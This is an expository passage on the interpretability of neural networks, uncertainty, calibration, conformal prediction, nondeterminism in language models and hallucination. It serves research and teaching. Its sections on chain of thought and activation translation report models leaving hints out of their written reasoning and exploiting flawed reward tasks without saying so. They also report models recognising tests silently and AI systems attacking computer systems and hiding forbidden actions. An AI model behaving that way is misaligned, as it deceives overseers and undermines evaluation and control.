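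This packing works well as long as the features seldom occur together, which is true of most topics in text. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that the networks packed features this way when they were rare but not when they were common.

To undo the packing, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Its input is the model's activations, meaning the values of its neurons, at one point in a text. It converts these into a much longer list of feature strengths, then rebuilds the activations from the list. Training minimises a loss of roughly this form:

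loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term penalizes using many features at once, and the researchers choose λ to set the strength of the penalty. Ideally, each feature represents one thing. To find out what that is, someone has to look at the texts in which the feature is strongest. People cannot do this by hand for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that has language models write the labels and then scores them.

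The activations that an autoencoder rebuilds differ from the originals. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting the rebuilt activations back into the model at a single layer usually made it as bad at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was an extrapolation about the autoencoders of the time, but it suggests that the labelled features left out much of what the model was using.

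Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce an overwhelming number of feature activations, from thousands to millions, many of them concerned with syntax or particular words. The researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9. The strongest features in the ordinary version concerned arithmetic and digits, while those in the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. A judge using the averaged features picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones.

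Researchers may also have given up on single neurons too early. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to a model's running computation at once. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One advantage of neurons is that obtaining them doesn't require training a second network.

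### Following one computation

A list of features shows what a model represents, but not how one feature leads to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to replace the model's neurons. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the model's next word, and drew the result as a graph. They removed the weaker connections and grouped related features by hand. Wherever the replacement differed from the real model, they added the difference back as an error term, which nobody can interpret.

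One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". This suggests that the model was not just recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

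The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers tested it by changing the real model's activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the middle step, since the prompt still mentioned only Dallas.

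The researchers roughly estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even in these they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. By design, the stand-in does not replace attention, the part of the model that moves information between words, so a graph cannot show why the model drew on one word rather than another.

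Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against exaggerating what the method can do for safety. If someone uses it to look for dangerous behaviour and finds none, there is still a significant chance that it missed the relevant computation.

### What models write about their reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like an explanation that anyone can read. Lindsey and colleagues compared some of them with the model's underlying computation. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the graph. Another problem required the model to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it could not do, and multiply the result by 5. The prompt included the statement that a person had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4.

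The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when the correct value is about 0.755. According to the graph, it had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps led to those instead. Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues measured how common such omissions are. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left it out in 75% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 61%. Omissions were more common on harder questions.

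The same researchers also trained a model on six tasks, each with a deliberate flaw that let the model earn full marks for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the tasks its written reasoning mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of cases.

A hint of this kind takes almost no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything down. When a task is too long for a model to finish without recording intermediate results, the text has to contain some of the real work, and a reader has a better chance of noticing a problem. But this advantage depends on what models can do without writing, which is changing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning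 of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Translating activations into text

If the written reasoning leaves something out, the activations may still contain it. Researchers can read them with the Jacobian lens, which picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. This requires training examples that pair activations with correct descriptions, which are hard to obtain because nobody knows in general what a set of activations represents.

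Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this. One copy of the model turns the activations into a short text. A second copy receives only the text and rebuilds the activations from it. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as follows:

share explained = 1 − (rebuilding error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

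A score of 0 means that the text adds nothing to a guess, and 1 means that the rebuilding is perfect. The versions the researchers tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A text can score well without being true or even readable, and the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the texts and translated them into French. This made the rebuilding only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

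Translations of a model's activations into text have been most convincing when they led to something people could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translated activations indicated that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

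The researchers also looked for signs that a model was representing its situation as a test without stating this in its output. This matters because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in use. They translated the model's activations into text at 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of these texts referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions. On 7 of those 10 evaluations, the model's own output never mentioned a test. The method also missed cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the translations did.

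The translations also contain many invented claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Themes are right more often than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the passage, because they could check those against the text. They have no comparable way to check claims about what the model was representing. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

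The translator also requires a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for every position it examines in a text, so covering the whole of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. It describes the activations at one point but does not show the steps that led to them, which circuit tracing can do. And because the method starts from a model that can already write, it does not directly help users of the skin classifier.

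Translation may still be the more useful tool for investigating language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents look for a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Agents given translations could identify the goal without seeing any of the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

### The change of priorities

Two leading research groups have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. Anthropic's team, which did much of the work on sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, announced a similar change in December 2026.

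Lindsey explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Researchers have done this for a small network that does one kind of arithmetic, but a complete account of large models has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led to such behaviour without waiting for a full theory of the network.

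Anthropic has used translated activations in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the translations as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods, since individual claims in them are often false. A worrying translation gives investigators something to check, as it did with the Russian answers, but finding none is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

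## Why the outputs of learned systems are uncertain

The network that gave the score of 0.92 learned from photographs of other people's skin. However well the score is explained, it is informative only if this patient's lesion follows the same patterns. Philosophers call the step from observed cases to unobserved ones induction. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) points out that a model learned by induction is never provably correct. It remains a hypothesis however many photographs support it, and its predictions are just as hypothetical.

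### Chance and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish uncertainty that comes from chance (aleatoric) from uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge (epistemic). Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds both that a tossed coin will land heads and that the word *kichwa* means "head" rather than "tail". They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they couldn't look up how the coin will land.

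A score of 0.5 from the skin classifier is ambiguous in the same way. Perhaps half of all lesions that look exactly like this one in a photograph are melanomas. A network trained on every such photograph would still output 0.5, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the doctor needs other evidence, such as a biopsy. Or perhaps the lesion belongs to a rare type with only three examples in the training set. In that case the uncertainty is epistemic, and a few hundred more examples might move the score to 0.02 or 0.98.

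Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace epistemic uncertainty to two sources. The chosen kind of model may be too simple to express how photographs relate to diagnoses, or training may not have found the best parameters for it. Deep networks are usually flexible enough to express the relationship, but finding good parameters for them takes a lot of data, so much uncertainty can remain where examples are sparse.

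### Where the division blurs

Whether more data would help depends on the kind of data. Two lesions that look identical in a close-up may differ under a dermatoscope, so adding the dermatoscope image can remove uncertainty that was aleatoric when the developers had only close-ups. It can also add epistemic uncertainty, because the network has more to learn from the same number of patients. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the extreme example of a dice roll, which is no longer random once someone has measured every relevant physical quantity. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) objects that some randomness in fundamental physics is part of the theory, so no richer model could remove it.

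Researchers often measure the two kinds by comparing the predictions of several networks:

- total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction
- aleatoric part = average entropy of the separate predictions
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric part

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit when the predicted probability is 0.5, and 0 when it is 0 or 1. If two networks both output 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one outputs 0 and the other outputs 1, their average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that some researchers would conclude nearly the opposite about the second case. They define epistemic uncertainty by how many models are still compatible with the data, and would call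 it low here because only two remain.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and his co-authors cite experiments from 2024 in which the two had a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means that both put the inputs in the same order. The epistemic estimate then adds almost no information to the aleatoric one. The estimation methods may cause part of this correlation. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trained the two estimates through separate parameters and towards separate targets, which made them much less correlated on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse.

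Better methods cannot remove every difficulty, because the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data would remove, conflicts with the usual measure of it. Young proved this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) with an abstract example. For a rough clinical version, suppose the developers photograph only pale skin, and a certain pattern on dark skin is either always melanoma or always harmless. No number of photographs of pale skin will reveal which, so by the definition this uncertainty is not epistemic. But the measure counts all of it as epistemic, because anyone who knew the fact would have no uncertainty left. A single biopsy of the pattern on dark skin would settle the matter.

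Young treats this as a separate kind of uncertainty, which only data from a different source can remove. Comparing separately trained networks may not reveal it. Young proved that, under some training conditions, the networks' disagreement shrinks to zero while this uncertainty stays as large as before.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, still find no universally accepted definition of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from the decision instead, and measuring uncertainty by the loss a person should expect after choosing the best available action. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to remove a patch of skin that has probability *p* of being melanoma, and that a missed melanoma is a loss of 20 and an unnecessary operation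 a loss of 1. The expected loss is 20*p* if she leaves the patch alone and 1 − *p* if she removes it. The expected loss of the better option is highest when *p* is about 0.05, so her uncertainty in this sense is greatest there rather than at 0.5, where she should clearly operate.

### What a test set guarantees

Developers can estimate how often the classifier errs without settling any of this. They run it on the test set and count the mistakes. If the test cases are independent draws from the same source as the future cases, and had no influence on the network, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the count can be. With probability at least 1 − δ,

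|true error − test error| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

where *n* is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. For *n* = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the classifier errs on 5% of the test cases, its true error rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so it holds for a network that nobody understands as well as for a checklist.

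Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The smartphone app, tested on 3,820 photographs, has a margin of 2.2 points. The margin for the share of melanomas a classifier misses is based only on the melanomas in the test set. The Heidelberg network missed 8 of 106 melanomas on dermatoscope images, or 7.5%, and the formula gives a margin of 13 points. A sharper calculation for low rates gives a range of about 3% to 14%, which is still wide for a potentially fatal disease.

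The margin also grows when developers use the same test set to choose among networks. If they compare 100 finished networks on 10,000 cases, the margin that covers all of them at once is 2.0 points instead of 1.4.

The guarantee covers an average, but as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case. An overall error rate of 5% could mean 1% for nine tenths of patients and 41% for the remaining tenth. Developers can discover this by testing that tenth separately, if they think of it and have enough cases, but they cannot keep narrowing the group until it contains only this patient.

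### Cases from elsewhere

The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases come from a different source, a change called distribution shift. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare it to estimating a coin's bias from a series of tosses when someone may swap the coin. Such a shift can occur when a clinic buys another camera or begins to treat an older population. The Heidelberg network was trained on dermatoscope images, so some of its extra misses on close-ups may be due to distribution shift, while others may occur because close-ups show less. It is not possible to tell from the counts alone how many misses are due to each cause.

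A network can score better on a test set by learning something that will fail later. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin classifier that came to rely heavily on surgical ink. If the test photographs also show this ink, relying on it improves the test score but does not help with a patient whose skin no doctor has marked yet.

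D'Amour and colleagues were mainly concerned with a less obvious failure, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but may behave differently in use. One of their examples is an epidemic. In its early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the daily rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. This rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Only the growth rate can be estimated from early data, so both versions fit the early weeks equally well. But the standard model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the ten-day version, and under 5% in the two-day version.

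Something similar happens in image classifiers. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test set did little to predict its score on the pixelated photographs.

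The copies gave different answers even on tests where their scores agreed. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images, and on 51% of a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. For a larger network trained on far more data, the figures were 6% and 25%. So a patient's result can depend on which random numbers the developers used, even if every copy would have passed the same test.

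The medical results were less clear-cut. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin classifier also varied more within some skin types than overall, but D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. Only one skin type showed variation that looked unlikely to be sampling noise.

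The cause is not specific to small networks, though these networks are old and the larger one disagreed with its copies less often. Developers cannot use a test set to choose between models that differ only on cases it does not contain, and Young's example shows that even unlimited data from the same source may not help. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests on cases unlike the training data, such as photographs from a new camera. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on measured uncertainty instead. The measured value can fall as models grow, even when the training data are still limited or the new cases come from a different source.

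### Errors that come before the probability

*Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps at which an analysis can go wrong. People turn a real-world goal into a goal for a particular set of data, then into a mathematical problem, then into an algorithm, and finally into code. If any of these steps goes badly, the resulting probability can be misleading.

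One case combines seven trials of microcredit, or small loans in developing countries. The researchers who ran the trials had to decide what counts as a benefit and how to record it, for instance whether a goat in rural Mexico is consumption or an investment. All seven trials measured business profits, but only five measured household consumption. The choice of mathematics also mattered, because the average effect of a loan can be positive even if only a few borrowers gain and some lose. The estimated average was also sensitive to removing less than 1% of the data.

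The stated uncertainty in a forecast of the 2020 American presidential election was wrong because of a mistake at the mathematical step. The forecasters had to make an assumption about how opinion and polling errors in different states are related, because there were too few past elections to estimate this from data alone. They noticed only after publication that some of their ranges were implausible, and they had to revise the model in public.

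In the later steps, an algorithm may only approximate the solution to the mathematical problem, and code may contain errors. For much of the 1970s and 1980s, NASA failed to detect ozone loss that its sensors could measure, because of an unexpected side effect of how its software prepared the data.

The skin classifier's score depends on similar steps. Even if all the training labels are right, the loss function may penalize a missed melanoma no more than a false alarm, or the clinic's software may distort the photograph when resizing it. In either case the classifier can still output 0.92, and a user couldn't detect the problem from that score alone.

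### Why a chatbot's answers vary

The skin classifier returns one number, and repeating the calculation normally gives the same result. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. At every step the language model calculates a score *z* for each token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*

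*T* is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action:

| Next action | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
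| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At a temperature of 1, about one in fifty customers with identical requests would get a denial. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, so a developer who fixes its starting value and keeps everything else the same can reproduce the result.

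A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to the truth of the statements they form. A false statement can consist entirely of high-probability tokens, so answers that vary little can still be false.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

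The same prompt can produce different answers because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps three digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software orders the additions differently for different batch sizes. So the number of other people using the service can slightly change the model's scores for the next token. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), running a prompt in a batch of 8 instead of alone changed the answer from token 58 onwards, while batches of 32 and 128 made no difference.

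Such tiny changes affect which token ranks first only when the top two scores are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%) in a small model, and at all 62 the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. That rate is low, but models that reason at length may write thousands of tokens, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

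Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on benchmark scores by running models at a temperature of 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With more precise, 32-bit arithmetic, this fell to zero. A small lead on such a test may therefore reflect the hardware. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this kind of variation is similar across models, so it is not the most likely explanation when one model beats another.

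Thinking Machines made all 1,000 answers identical by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This increased the time for a test workload from 26 seconds to 42. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model to keep its top two scores further apart, which reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

The outputs of AI agents also vary because agents act on what they find. Hydari and Iqbal point out that one different token can lead to a different search or refund decision, and the result becomes part of the input for the next step. Developers can keep the arithmetic and the random numbers the same from run to run, but a web page or a customer's account may still have changed in between.

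## How uncertainty is measured and reported

The score of 0.92 would be easy to act on if 92 of every 100 lesions with that score were melanomas. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The statistician Philip Dawid set out this requirement for weather forecasts in 1982. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

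### Calibration error

A single lesion cannot show whether 0.92 was the right number, because it either is a melanoma or is not. Developers therefore sort many answers into groups by stated confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers) × |average confidence − share right|

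Suppose a system gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, and all of it comes from overconfidence in the first group.

Real systems give many different confidence scores, so developers have to choose how to group the answers, and their choice affects the calibration error. Suppose 30 of the 60 answers in the first group had a confidence of 0.85 and were all right, while the other 30 had a confidence of 0.95 and only 18 were right. The average confidence is still 0.9 and 48 answers are still right, so a developer who puts all 60 in one group gets 0.06 again. If the developer splits them by score into two groups, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.35, and the calibration error rises to 0.15. Calibration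 errors from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers grouped the answers in the same way.

A system with no calibration error can still be useless. If 15% of a clinic's lesions are melanomas, a program that ignores the photograph and always outputs 0.15 is perfectly calibrated. Suppose another program scores 200 of 1,000 lesions at 0.55 and the other 800 at 0.05, and 110 of the first group and 40 of the second are melanomas. This program is also perfectly calibrated, but it helps the doctor decide whom to examine first.

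The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does distinguish the two. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for anything else, so a lower score is better. The program that always outputs 0.15 gets 0.128 and the classifier gets 0.088.

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the network. A popular method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a temperature *T*, as in chatbots. Developers choose the *T* that best fits a held-out set of cases. In a yes-or-no classifier, a *T* above 1 moves the predicted probabilities towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. Temperature scaling doesn't change how such a classifier ranks patients, so it cannot separate melanomas from harmless moles if the network gives them the same score.

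### Sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives the user a set of possible answers with a guarantee of how often the set contains the correct one. This frequency is the coverage. To get 90% coverage from the skin classifier, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 lesions with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
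2. For each lesion, calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A high result means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, calculate the same quantity for every possible diagnosis, and return all the diagnoses at or below the cut-off.

The 90th position comes from the formula (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration cases and 1 − α is the target. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

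Suppose the cut-off is 0.70. For a score of 0.92, melanoma gets 0.08 and "harmless" gets 0.92, so the set contains only melanoma. For a score of 0.55, melanoma gets 0.45 and "harmless" gets 0.55, so the set contains both, and the doctor knows that the photograph is not enough to decide between them.

The guarantee has a short proof. If the new patient's lesion and the other 99 all come from the same source, and no two results are equal, the new lesion's result is equally likely to take any position from smallest to largest. The set contains the correct diagnosis whenever that result is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of exactly 90%. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works or how accurate it is. A poor network also reaches 90%, but only by returning large sets that often contain every diagnosis.

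This probability is an average over patients. If one lesion in ten is a melanoma, the sets could contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of harmless lesions but only 45% of melanomas, and still reach 90% overall (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%). The developer can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off from 99 melanomas, and can do the same for any other group with enough cases. But statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

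The average is also over the sets of calibration cases that the developer might have collected. The true coverage of a finished system has a standard deviation around the target of about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases, and about 1 point with 999.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new lesion is no longer equally likely to fall in every position. If a clinic buys a camera that takes blurrier pictures, the network may give correct diagnoses lower probabilities, but the cut-off stays at 0.70. If a quarter of the new lesions have scores above it, coverage falls to 75%, and the clinic can't detect the drop from the sets alone. The clinic could restore the guarantee by recalibrating on lesions photographed with the new camera, once it knows their diagnoses.

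### Letting the system abstain

A set containing every diagnosis amounts to declining to answer. Selective prediction makes this an explicit option. The system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the photograph to a dermatologist. Researchers call the share of cases the system answers its "coverage" and plot accuracy on those cases against it. Raising the threshold usually raises accuracy and leaves more cases for people.

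In the example of 100 answers, the system gets 72 right if it answers everything. If it answers only the 60 cases with a confidence of 0.9, it gets 48 right, or 80%. A perfect ordering by confidence would put the 72 right answers first, so all 60 answers it gave would be right. If the developer corrects the calibration by changing every 0.9 to 0.8, the calibration error falls from 0.06 to zero, but the system still answers the same 60 cases and gets 80% of them right.

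Abstention depends on whether a system is less confident when it is wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) divides the gap between a real system and one that orders cases perfectly into five sources of error, and uses this division to explain why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. One of Rabanser's methods checks whether copies of the network saved at different stages of training agree on a case, and treats disagreement as a reason to abstain. This takes less computation than training several networks from scratch.

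Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can also abuse abstention, manipulating uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while keeping accuracy high. A lender, for example, could make its system appear unsure about applicants the lender would rather not serve, then turn them away as doubtful cases. A calibration audit can reveal this, because the system would be right about those applicants far more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser combines such audits with cryptographic checks on the computation the operator actually ran.

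### Why language models guess

Language models can abstain by writing "I don't know", but they often write something plausible and false, which researchers call a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting cases that a model had invented and they believed were real.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a large body of text, and persist because later training and testing reward guessing.

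The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible but false. A language model can take this test if someone counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model does badly, it must be giving too much probability to false statements, so it will also write them. The researchers prove that, apart from two correction terms that are often small,

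share of false outputs ≥ 2 × share of statements misclassified

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer a birthday it has not seen from those it has. Each birthday also has 364 possible wrong answers. To estimate how many such facts a model lacks, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample is missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if every statement in the text is true.

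One of the correction terms measures miscalibration. A model at this stage that never made such errors would have to be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities would not match the text it learned from. The later paper argues that finished systems can still avoid hallucinating, although the title of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper might suggest otherwise. For example, a program that answers using a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates.

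The second half of the argument is that most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, and developers who select for high scores will choose the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

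They propose that benchmarks penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. Each question would come with a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would expect to gain half a point. With *t* = 0, mistakes cost nothing and guessing always pays. Some examinations for people, including India's entrance tests for engineering and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties for the same reason.

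The researchers want these rules in the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if most other tests reward guessing. Stating the threshold allows a model to adjust to it. Testers could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains at the right times, without asking it for a percentage.

One objection is that the paper analyses incentives but does not test whether changing them reduces hallucination. It proves what a model should do to maximise its score and surveys the benchmarks, but it does not train a model under the new rules. Penalties also work only if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. If it has learned a popular misconception and assigns it 95% confidence, it will answer even at *t* = 0.9.

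Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats a biography with one false detail like a wholly invented one, though they suggest that degrees of error would be more natural. The best penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but that harm differs between users, so they settle for thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary. They expect web search to help only in part, because guessing can still improve a model's score when the search finds nothing useful.

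### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that measures this directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions, and models must answer without web search or other tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

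The firm defines the hallucination rate, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as follows:

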